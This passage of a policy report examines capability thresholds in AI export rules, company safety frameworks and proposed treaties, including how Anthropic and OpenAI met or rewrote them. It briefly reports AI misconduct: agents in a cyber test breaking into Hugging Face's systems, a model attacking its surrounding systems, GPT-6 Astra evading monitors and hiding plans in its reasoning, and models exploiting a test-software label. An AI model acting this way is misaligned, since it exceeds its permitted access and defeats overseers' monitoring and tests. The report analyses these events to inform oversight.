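| Condition | When it came due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that reach both 2022 limits need a licence for China | October 2022 to October 2023 | Evaded with the A800 and H800, then rewritten |
| Chips that reach the 2023 limits need a licence for China | From late 2023 | Evaded in part with the H20 |
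| The H20 needs a licence, which the government withholds | April 2025 | Waived from that summer, for a share of revenue |
| The government normally refuses licences for chips as fast as the H200 | December 2025 | Rewritten in January 2026 |
| Developers report models above 10²⁶ FLOP under the 2023 order | No known model before January 2025 | Untested |
| Developers meet extra EU duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | From August 2025 | Carried out at least in part; several leading developers signed the EU's code of practice |
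| The Commission adjusts the EU threshold as technology advances | No fixed date | Apparently not yet used |
| Large developers publish safety frameworks under California's law | From January 2026 | Carried out by leading developers |
| New York's duties apply above 10²⁶ FLOP | January 2027 | Untested |
| Developers may show covered models to the US government before release | From August 2026 | Unclear, because the threshold and the list of models are secret |

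## What happened when AI models reached the companies' own thresholds?

The US government keeps its threshold for reviewing AI models secret, but the leading developers publish theirs in frontier safety frameworks. These policies require safeguards when a model is found to have dangerous abilities. In 2025 and 2026, models reached several of these thresholds. The companies usually added safeguards when they could do so without stopping work. Where a framework called for a halt, Anthropic removed the requirement before it applied, and OpenAI paused part of its work for a few weeks.

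### Three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the "Critical" level if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a novel one.

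Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach one.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that evades control |
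| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |
| Required response | Listed protections and published risk reports | High: safeguards before release. Critical: also halt development until the company has specified safeguards | A written case that the model is safe, approved before release |
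| Who may change the text | The board, after consulting a separate trust | The chief executive or a delegate, after the safety group's advice | Google, which plans to review it at least yearly |
| Competitors | Anthropic promises to delay only if it clearly leads, or if its close competitors are all careful | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Google's compliance may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

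Thresholds that sound similar can be set at very different levels. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is met if a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. The two companies measure progress differently, but a laboratory moving three times as fast as before would probably meet Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's. Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, although cyber ability led to the US government's restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 and to OpenAI's most serious finding.

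### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's clause resembles the release clauses in the naval treaties. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, though this is a low bar if the rival is reckless. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI alone decides whether it has met these conditions.

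Under Article 25 of the 1936 naval treaty, the limit held until an outsider broke it. Anthropic's clause has the opposite default, because the company promises to delay development or release only if it finds that its competitors give it no reason to hurry. In the first of two cases, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and it has "clear evidence" that nobody else soon will. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that it has contained catastrophic risks, and Anthropic would delay as needed to match them.

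Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic says it worries about most. Anthropic must delay only if the evidence about its competitors is strong, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information, so uncertainty also favours continuing. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

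### Precautionary findings in 2025

Anthropic's earlier policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Most of the company's models needed only ASL-2. A model past the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons needed ASL-3, which added answer filters and stronger protection against theft of the model.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. Since October 2024 its policy had required stronger safeguards unless it could make a positive argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Karnofsky had recommended placing the burden of proof this way, and here the rule worked as intended. Anthropic later said that the need to comply had pushed it to build better filters, and that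 the cost was reasonable.

However, the company had edited the policy twice that spring. In the original 2023 version, it promised to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. By March 2025, with ASL-3 models approaching, it had not fully defined ASL-4, and it dropped the promise, saying that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels.

The other edit came on 14 May, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, so its defences no longer had to stop them from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting dangerous answers from a model, and that a trick for bypassing its filters was more likely to cause this than theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic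 cannot expect outsiders to see the timing as a coincidence when it lowered the standard a week before having to meet it.

OpenAI reached its first High classification in July 2025, for the biological abilities of ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer. It too acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the system could help a novice make a weapon, and released it with extra filters and monitoring. It had publicly begun preparing for this a month earlier.

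Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and the company said it had started a response plan. That August it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with additional safeguards because the model had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, also passed the cyber alert threshold, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. Alert thresholds are practical when tests are uncertain because they give engineers time to build safeguards before the company has to decide whether a model is dangerous. But unless someone outside the company decides when a model has moved beyond the alert zone, the company can keep it there indefinitely.

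The precautionary approach probably worked in part because all these safeguards let the companies keep selling their models. A false alarm meant some engineering work and some wrongly refused questions.

### A dispute over one sentence

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misuse, and also safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misbehavior. OpenAI replied that it needed these only if a model could also act independently over long periods, and that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could.

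Each side could cite the document. The column listing required safeguards contains no such exception, but the neighbouring column, which describes the danger, mentions models that combine cyber ability with long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading is possible, but it narrows a rule based on a description of why the rule exists. The Reagan administration tried something similar with the ABM Treaty in 1985, and Congress could stop it by withholding money. OpenAI interprets its own framework, but California law requires it to follow the framework it publishes, so a regulator could in principle test the reading in court.

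### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic had a second threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model reached it, the company had to publish a case identifying the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

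Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 ended the commitment to hold back any model that lacked the required safeguards. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide measures by itself.

The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

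Anthropic also said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the tests no longer showed how high the risk was, a problem Karnofsky had warned about. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to assess the risk, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that such uncertain evidence persuaded few people.

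OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for Critical biological ability. The tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, mostly with unpublished laboratory data so that the model cannot have seen the answers.

| What the model had to predict | Score that would suggest Critical ability | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a virus shell assemble properly | 0.60 | 0.53 |
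| How mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus and its host evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The model fell short of all four thresholds, but OpenAI called them preliminary and had set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It was also retiring two older tests. In one, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions used a label left in the test software to infer that there was only one right answer. On an easier test of laboratory troubleshooting, Astra scored 48 percent, above the 36 percent warning level that OpenAI had based on expert scores, and OpenAI thought that test was nearly too easy to be useful too. Companies have little better evidence than this about whether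 their models could help create a new pathogen.

The third reason was that one company might be unable to implement the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop top-priority theft attempts by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

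These arguments support different changes. Ambiguous tests are a reason to write better thresholds, or to act whenever a company can't rule out danger, as Anthropic had done in 2025. They don't show that a pause would be wrong once the danger is clear. The argument about competition is a serious objection to pausing, but it assumes that competitors would neither pause themselves nor face pressure to do so, and Anthropic had not yet tested that assumption.

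### Was it a broken promise?

Critics start with Anthropic's own earlier statements. In its summary of the October 2024 revision, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic had clearly presented the policy as unconditional. In the commenter's view, Anthropic could have said from the beginning if it meant to comply only as long as others did, so the change to a conditional promise was "massive".

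A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

However, the footnote makes Anthropic's position harder to defend. The company already had a conditional exemption for the danger it described, and by its own account that danger had not arisen. It could have kept the old text and used the clause if a reckless competitor appeared. Instead, it removed the duty in advance for every case except the two in which competition is no obstacle.

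Anthropic did not break the rules of its policy. It followed the amendment procedure, published the new text and explained its reasons at length, and no model had met the conditions for a pause. But employees, customers and legislators had relied on a promise about what the company would do when its models became dangerous, and it withdrew that promise as the models approached the thresholds. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds suggests that formally keeping the promise might have been worse, because the company might have skewed its measurements to avoid having to act on it.

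### The research threshold moves

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy kept a threshold for automated research, described as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which models improve, or only doubling what each researcher gets done. In April Anthropic revised the wording to specify the pace at which models improve.

Making two years' progress in one year is a much higher bar than doubling how much researchers get done. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of training, a ninefold gain. Progress compounds, so two years' progress in one year is 9 × 9, an 81-fold gain. Researchers who get twice as much done would usually achieve far less, because experiments still need chips and time. Anthropic had picked the higher bar, which a model would reach later.

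In July, Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. It decided that a dramatic speedup from AI tools would not count if other obstacles offset it and left the overall pace of progress unchanged, since the aim was to catch the start of runaway acceleration. The pace must now be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must plausibly be a major cause.

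Each change has a sensible explanation, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, both changes made the threshold harder to reach during the months when the company's models were taking over more of its research. One phrase made it easier to reach, because the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or *expects* the doubling.

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main cause. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the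 evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not observed the required effect from current ones. This is compatible with METR's estimate, since well-specified tasks are only part of what AI systems do and are among the easiest to automate.

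The finding is good evidence that a company can declare an inconvenient threshold crossed. But crossing it had become much less inconvenient since Anthropic dropped the duty to pause, and by November the main consequences were paperwork and security projects the company had already begun. Not declaring it could also have been risky, because an outside evaluator had just published a figure close to the threshold and a company that misleads investors about its risks can face lawsuits.

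### What the finding required

The policy lists what Anthropic will do about automated research:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from its own staff
- test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- get better at finding holes in its filters than the outside researchers it pays to look for them
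- publish risk reports on all this, with review by at least one independent expert party

The outside review is the firmest of these duties. It applies whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the research threshold) and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer must see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish criticism. Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months, so the next was due by February 2027.

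As the policy is worded, a *model* is highly capable if it crosses the threshold, but Anthropic found the threshold met because of models it did not yet have, so it could argue that no current model triggers the mandatory review. The promises about competitors are worded more broadly and apply if Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, but they would require a delay only if Anthropic were clearly ahead or its competitors were all demonstrably careful.

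So the finding did not oblige Anthropic to pause training, withhold a model or slow down.

### Anthropic slows down anyway

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

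In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose the benefits. But he was convinced that developers needed to slow down, and he presented Anthropic's steps as a demonstration of the rules he wanted governments to adopt, including a legal speed limit. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

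The steps went well beyond what Anthropic's policy required. They also weaken the company's February argument a little, since Anthropic slowed down alone, with strong competitors and no guarantee that they would do the same. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than waiting for security that may take years and require a government's help. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, presumably because research continued at Anthropic and elsewhere.

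These steps are voluntary, so Anthropic can reverse them. The release pause comes closest to a capability-triggered commitment because it ends when the filters are good enough, but the company decides what counts as good enough.

### Did GPT-6 Astra reach "Critical"?

OpenAI's framework requires a stricter response than Anthropic's. If a model reaches Critical ability, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

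OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated this when the model went on sale two days later. Press reports from August were accurate at the time but predate this decision. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote on 18 August that it may have reached the threshold.

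The evidence was fairly strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks on known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials run by experts, its attack took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file.

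### What OpenAI stopped

A separate incident had already interrupted training. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

On 7 August, OpenAI first said that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that gave the model access to software tools. By 18 August a significant number of tasks were still paused, along with the largest planned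 training run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first statement.

Whether this was the halt that the framework required depends on how one reads the framework. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August under the new controls. OpenAI can argue that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified good enough safeguards, and that it specified them at once. But the framework describes security controls only for High models. It contains no Critical standard against which an outsider could check OpenAI's actions, so within a few weeks the company both wrote the standard and judged that it had met it.

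In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework, which some reports described as a rewrite, but two weeks later it classified Astra using the 2025 definitions. On 28 September it was still "working on a framework" for documenting the safety of training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. When the 2025 text appeared, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had complained that the text did not specify, in its sections on safeguards, how certain the company had to be that they worked, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

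It is fair to ask how certain OpenAI should have been about Astra, because its test results were mixed. In a test of tricks for getting help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, its predecessor tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards that justified the release. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

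The Critical threshold slowed a valuable product, changed how OpenAI ran its research and limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The Hugging Face incident probably had as much effect, since it caused the two-week pause and exposed the lack of monitoring before anyone had classified Astra.

The labels below give the status of each condition when it came due. In some rows, "Carried out" is a generous label because the company itself judged whether it had kept its promise.

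| Condition | When it came due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic defines the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Spring 2025 | Rewritten in March 2025 |
| Anthropic adds ASL-3 safeguards unless it can show that a model is far from the weapons threshold | May 2025 | Carried out, after narrowing the security standard |
| OpenAI adds safeguards before releasing a model with High biological ability | July 2025 | Carried out |
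| Google DeepMind prepares safeguards when a model passes an alert threshold | From 2025 | Carried out, by its own account |
| OpenAI adds safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with High cyber ability | February 2026 | Disputed; waived if the critics' reading is right |
| Anthropic publishes a case on sabotage risk once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Threshold not declared by February 2026 | Untested; Anthropic published a similar report anyway |
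| Anthropic holds back any model that lacks the required safeguards | Models were approaching the higher thresholds in early 2026 | Rewritten in February 2026 |
| Anthropic gets outside review of redacted risk reports on models past the research threshold | With the next report, due by February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic delays if it clearly leads or its competitors are all careful | No public finding that either case applies | Untested |
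| OpenAI halts development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | August 2026 | Carried out in part |
| OpenAI updates its framework before any model reaches Critical | By September 2026 | Waived; OpenAI had announced a revision but used the old definitions |
| OpenAI or Google relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has none | No known case | Untested |

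## What would make an AI trigger hold?

The lessons of treaty drafting apply only partly to AI. A treaty binds a government to other governments, while most AI triggers are promises that a company's own board can amend. AI abilities also change faster than weapons did. Japan took about four years to build *Yamato*, but Finke notes that one developer finished a data centre for frontier AI in about four months. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

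Tests of AI ability are also less settled than measurements of yield or tonnage. Seismologists could disagree by a factor of three about the yield of a Soviet explosion, but they were all estimating kilotons. AI evaluators have no common unit, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Some differences between AI and weapons would help an AI trigger hold. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement could start with those two countries. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so the chips are easier to trace than most weapons parts. The draft agreement would ban unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

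That advantage shrinks as methods improve. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the draft, estimate that the required computing falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 37 in three years and 12 in four, which is below the 16-chip limit. They would therefore also restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to inspect.

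### A pause that gets harder to police

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down. In the simplest version of the model, the follower catches up after

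*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With *δ* at 0.132 and *u* at 3.9, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. (The full model, in which better AI speeds up research, uses slightly different values.)

Now suppose both countries pause their AI at its current level but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. The later a country starts cheating, the less time it therefore needs to get ahead. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later, even though the visible gap would be the same.

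The next step is deterrence. In arbitrary units, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back to 1.0. Suppose inspectors would make *m* findings a month on average against an active cheat. They then catch it within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops paying when

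*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/*w* = 0.383/*w*

so halving the time available doubles the monitoring needed. But each country gains only 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, and will not pay more than that for monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 units for each unit of *m*.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Cost to each country, against a gain of 1.5 |
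|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but neither would find it worthwhile.

These dates depend heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Cooperation is supportable until |
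|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader's own cheating also gets faster | Month 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |

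The example stops applying at month 31.8 of Gan's 36-month pause. From then on, a cheat would have too little time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from forecasters' judgments. In the model, a country counts as having lost once its rival overtakes it during the pause, even though in the same calibration a leader that waited out all 36 months would still be first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm and cost only money, whereas Coe and Vaynman found that the secrets inspectors learn are often the real obstacle.

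A rate of 0.032 findings a month would also be a weak deterrent. Cheating at the start of the pause would succeed 68 percent of the time, and a country would comply only because the gamble isn't worth it on average. To hold the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent, a government would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

The direction of Gan's result is more believable than its dates because it depends only on frozen abilities and growing computing power. A treaty that also limited new chips would therefore slow the trend. This trend also means a response time that looks safe at signing can become too slow. Detecting a violation after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. Gan suggests detection standards that tighten on a schedule, or an earlier restart.

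### When should limits loosen?

Finke compares seven conditions for raising or ending an international cap on training compute, using four criteria. The most important is accuracy, which is whether a condition tracks the real danger even when companies try to game it. The others are whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, whether it leaves each state enough sovereignty (including a way out), and whether earlier treaties used it successfully.

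| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; all parties must agree to end the limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High | Developers can prepare for it and lobby over renewal |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | Parties dispute whether an exit is legitimate |
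| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Weak systems can be safe when stronger ones aren't, and someone could stage an incident |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | A state whose participation is essential can hold out |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Nobody agrees on how much is enough |
| Parties specify the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium | They may never agree |

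Safety progress gets the only high grade for accuracy, but Finke's own example shows how hard it is to test. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten questions, and none found a way to get all ten answers. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

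The trouble with Finke's default is that the limits end after five years unless the parties agree to extend them, so a government that wants to resume development only has to reject every proposal. Under Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty, by contrast, a new kind of missile defence stayed banned until both sides agreed on limits. Finke's default may still be justified, because it would make it easier to get countries to sign.

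The notice period is also awkward if Gan is even roughly right. A country that had to wait four months before responding to cheating would need a catch-up time of almost 11 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that about four months into the pause. Finke was considering a different case, in which an outsider builds up its chips. A treaty probably needs to release countries much faster after a proven breach than after a general change of circumstances.

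Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough. Their proposed agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, possibly for decades. Before lifting the limits, governments might require alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, to have a years-long record of solving problems and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. They might also require strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

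These conditions describe what one would want to know before continuing. But the same paper argues that far harder alignment problems are likely to appear only in much more capable systems, which the agreement would forbid anyone to build. Researchers would therefore build their good record on the easier problems, and experts could reasonably keep disputing whether it would carry over to the harder ones. The paper also doesn't name a body to declare a consensus. The American promise to join the landmine ban had a similar gap, since it depended on "suitable" alternatives that nobody had defined. When the condition for lifting a limit is vague, disputes over it at least leave the limit in place, which is the cautious outcome, as long as governments stay in the agreement.

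### A legal speed limit

Amodei wants a narrower rule in national law. A developer that finishes a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

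One advantage of this trigger is that nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. The wait also starts without anyone deciding to impose it, and it gives testers time to find a fault in a model before that model helps to build the next one.

The best objection to a waiting period is that research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait before each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they aren't independent. These delays are all shorter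 than the "extra year or two" that Amodei's first essay on the subject argued could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland supports the rule as a first step but wants a longer wait.

Lifland's figure also depends on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a developer could release a series of modest upgrades and argue that none was "significantly" better than the last.

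In Gan's model, a different problem arises if only one country adopts such a rule. Making the leader's researchers use older models cut the risk of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 percent, but raised the combined risk from both countries from 80 to 87 percent. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up with dangerous systems of its own. The increase in combined risk depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, catastrophe is nearly certain either way, and the rule lowers the risk from 99 to 97 percent.

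Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between this version and Amodei's proposal as a sign of investor pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the voluntary version to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei answers that voluntary steps can't be enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone. A law may be some way off. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but quotes a professor of public affairs who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

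*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a proposal Amodei makes in addition to the speed limit, which is to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is a full capability trigger, which someone would have to draft.

### Rewriting a weak trigger

Suppose a company publishes this promise: "If our evaluations show that a model could dramatically accelerate AI research, we will take appropriate measures. We may depart from this policy if competitors do not follow similar rules, and we may update it at any time." The company could hardly break this promise. The numbers in the revised version are invented, but each change addresses a failure described earlier.

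| Part | Weak version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "Dramatically accelerate AI research" | The model completes at least 15 of 40 secret research tasks, each about two weeks' work for an expert |
| Assessor | The company's staff | An outside evaluator whom a regulator chooses and pays |
| Default consequence | "Appropriate measures" | The company may not use the model to develop more capable AI until the evaluator confirms that listed safeguards work |
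| Deadline | None | The evaluator tests the model within 30 days of the end of training and rules within 90; if it is late, the hold continues |
| Release clause | Competitors lack similar rules | The regulator finds that a named competitor is using such a model without the safeguards, and lifts the hold after 14 days' public notice |
| Amendment rule | At any time | Stricter terms apply at once; looser terms apply after six months, and never to a model already in training |

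**Measure.** Suppose the drafters worry about a model that can do half of such tasks. A test of forty tasks gives only a rough estimate, so the drafters set the threshold at 15 instead of 20. If success on one task doesn't affect success on another, a model that can do half would score below 15 only about 4 percent of the time. But the lower threshold also causes more false alarms. A model that can do 30 percent of the tasks would reach 15 about one time in five, and one that can do 40 percent would reach it about two times in three. More tasks would reduce both errors, but experts have to write them and keep replacing them as models improve.

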